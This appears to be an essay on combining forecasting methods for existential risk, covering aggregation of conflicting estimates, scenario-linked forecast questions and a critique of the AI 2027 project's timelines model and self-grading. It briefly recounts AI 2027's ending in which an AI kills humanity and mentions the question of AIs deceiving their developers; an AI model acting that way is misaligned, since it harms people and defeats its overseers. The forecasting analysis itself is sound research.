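A team can avoid the circularity if it knows how strongly each method supports each cause. It can then multiply the odds and adjust for correlated errors, for example by using the effective number of methods. This works in principle, but nobody has measured how reliable games or Delphi panels are on existential risk. The team has to estimate the strength of each method's support itself, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions from the same table.

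When methods give conflicting estimates, the combined figure depends on how they are averaged. If a survey gives a risk of 0.1% and a model gives 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds, another common way to combine probabilities, gives about 1%. The team should report both original estimates and explain the difference, and give a combined figure only if a decision requires one.

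Stegenga's criticism is thus a strong objection to formulas that claim to settle every conflict, but it doesn't make varied evidence worthless, since a team with only one method would not have found the conflict. Cremer and Kemp also want the field to use varied approaches, partly because moral assumptions can affect which risks researchers study and how they define them. Some conflicts are about such values. In the Delphi survey, for example, experts disagreed about how much responsibility companies that provide data and computing power should bear. Saeri and colleagues point out that the answer depends largely on how people assign blame, so more data wouldn't settle it.

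For conflicts about facts, they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues tried a version of this with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, but the two groups had confirmed that they disagreed about the same question.

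### Attaching forecast questions to scenarios

If findings about 2075 conflict, a team can look for earlier events that the two sides predict differently. J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a systematic way to do this in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Scenario writers imagine several futures, then work out what people would see in the next few years if each one were approaching. They turn these signs into clusters of questions with clear deadlines, and forecasters estimate the answers.

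Scoblic and Tetlock wanted to bring together scenario planners and forecasters, who often work apart. Scenario planners explore surprising futures but seldom say how likely they are, while forecasters give probabilities but mostly for narrow, near-term events. A forecast on a single question, such as whether a treaty passes, says little about the long-term future, but forecasts on a cluster of questions can show whether several developments point in the same direction.

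Suppose a team has two scenarios for engineered pathogens. In one, governments cooperate and report leaks quickly. In the other, they hide them.

| Question, to resolve by the end of 2028 | Chance of yes if governments cooperate | Chance of yes if they hide leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Do the United States, China and the European Union all require companies to screen DNA orders? | 40% | 10% |
| Does a government refuse entry to a World Health Organization team investigating an outbreak? | 15% | 45% |
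| Does the price of making DNA fall by half? | 70% | 70% |

If the team considers the scenarios equally likely, a yes to the screening question puts the odds of cooperation at 4 to 1, or 80%. A no to the question about refused entry multiplies those odds by 0.85/0.55, or about 1.5, which raises the probability to 86%. This assumes that the answers are independent within each scenario. If both merely reflect better relations between the great powers, the probability should stay closer to 80%.

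The price question doesn't distinguish between the scenarios, although cheap DNA matters in both. Questions like this sound relevant, so writers can easily fill a cluster with them. Writers should estimate both columns before including a question, and drop it if the numbers are nearly equal.

The percentages also compare only these two scenarios. In a third, governments might report leaks but lack the hospitals to respond, so the team should reserve some probability for futures it hasn't described.

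The method gives researchers something to check within a few years, but they still can't check a distant forecast that soon. Karger and colleagues warn that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find for existential risk.

The Stanford scenarios already contain material for some questions. In Growth and Collapse, fusion achieves a net energy gain by 2025 and starts to supply the electricity grid in 2030. The grid prediction would make a good question once the writers specify how much electricity counts. The net gain prediction also needs a precise definition, because two judges could mark it differently. In December 2022, an American laboratory got about 3 megajoules from a fusion experiment after its lasers delivered 2 megajoules to the target, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

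### How AI 2027 joined its methods

*AI 2027* is a better-known attempt to combine several methods in one scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the story, an American company builds an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027. The company uses it to speed up AI research and has far more capable systems by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races ahead and its AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, it slows down and keeps control of its AI, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

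| Method | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Dates for computing power and AI abilities |
| About 25 tabletop exercises | Ideas about how companies and governments would react |
| Feedback from more than 100 people | Corrections and objections |

The writers drafted one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They wrote the more hopeful ending later, from roughly the same premises. Unlike the Stanford scenarios, the two versions let a reader ask which decisions separate a good outcome from a bad one.

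The methods mostly complement one another because each contributed something different. A tabletop exercise about a powerful AI in 2027 can't confirm that such an AI will exist by then. The writers also chose which feedback to accept, so the finished story doesn't show how many of the 100 people who gave feedback still disagreed with it.

The forecast of when AI would outperform the best programmers comes closer to triangulation. The team estimated the date in two ways, one based on the length of tasks that AI can complete and the other on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Both relied on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and on the forecasters' own judgement. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected a later date than the project's own forecasters did. Their disagreement is useful evidence, but readers can easily miss it in a story that can show only one date.

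Other AI scenario projects have also combined methods without a fixed rule for doing so. The Centre for Future Generations combined morphological analysis with expert groups inspired by Delphi. It warned that its approach might not suit other studies and called its account a transparent record rather than a universally replicable method. Readers can use such a record to find a weak step, but not to judge whether another team would have written similar scenarios.

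### The dispute over the AI 2027 forecast

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the project's model of AI progress. He mainly criticized the assumption that progress may be faster than exponential. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In one version of the model, each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before.

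The total time for *n* doublings is then

*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

where *T* is the time for the first doubling. If *T* is 5 months, ten doublings take about 33 months, 20 take about 44, and infinitely many take 50. Now suppose that today's AI could handle only tasks a thousand times shorter, so that it needed 20 doublings instead of ten. It would reach the same goal only 11 months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be 50 months.

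titotal argued that such a curve produces a near date almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. The result depends mainly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the reduction were 5% instead, infinitely many doublings would take 100 months. titotal also found errors in the code and argued that the data didn't justify this kind of curve.

Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms, and the team corrected the mistakes. He defended the curve on conceptual grounds, arguing that a person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills. He also argued that an AI that equals people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on task length, and steady doubling would never produce such an AI.

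This is a good argument that the doublings will get faster at some point, but it doesn't show that the change has begun or that 10% is the right figure. The team should have given the date for several rates of acceleration, so that readers could see how much it depended on the rate.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a new model in December 2025 and has continued to revise its forecasts. The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The original corrections had changed the forecast much less. The authors had warned from the start that 2027 was not their median forecast and that most of them expected things to take longer.

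In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated very roughly that the measurable quantities had advanced at 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI agents reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025. The best actual models scored about 75% that summer.

A reader can use the 65% figure to adjust the story's dates. In the story, an AI that outperforms the best programmers arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028. This assumes that progress stays at 65% of the predicted pace, although the story depends on AI speeding up its own development.

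The group deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to be proven wrong and for publishing the grades. But it graded its own work, and grading a qualitative prediction such as "agents are useful but unreliable" takes a lot of judgment. Outsiders could grade the same predictions without seeing the group's grades. For comparison, they should also grade a simple forecast that continues the trends from early 2025, because many people expected AI agents to improve that year.

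Even a perfect score for 2025 would provide little evidence about the claims that matter most, such as whether an AI will deceive its developers or whether two governments will refuse to slow down. It is fairest to use the grades to adjust the dates and to keep those claims in separate rows of the table, each with its own evidence.
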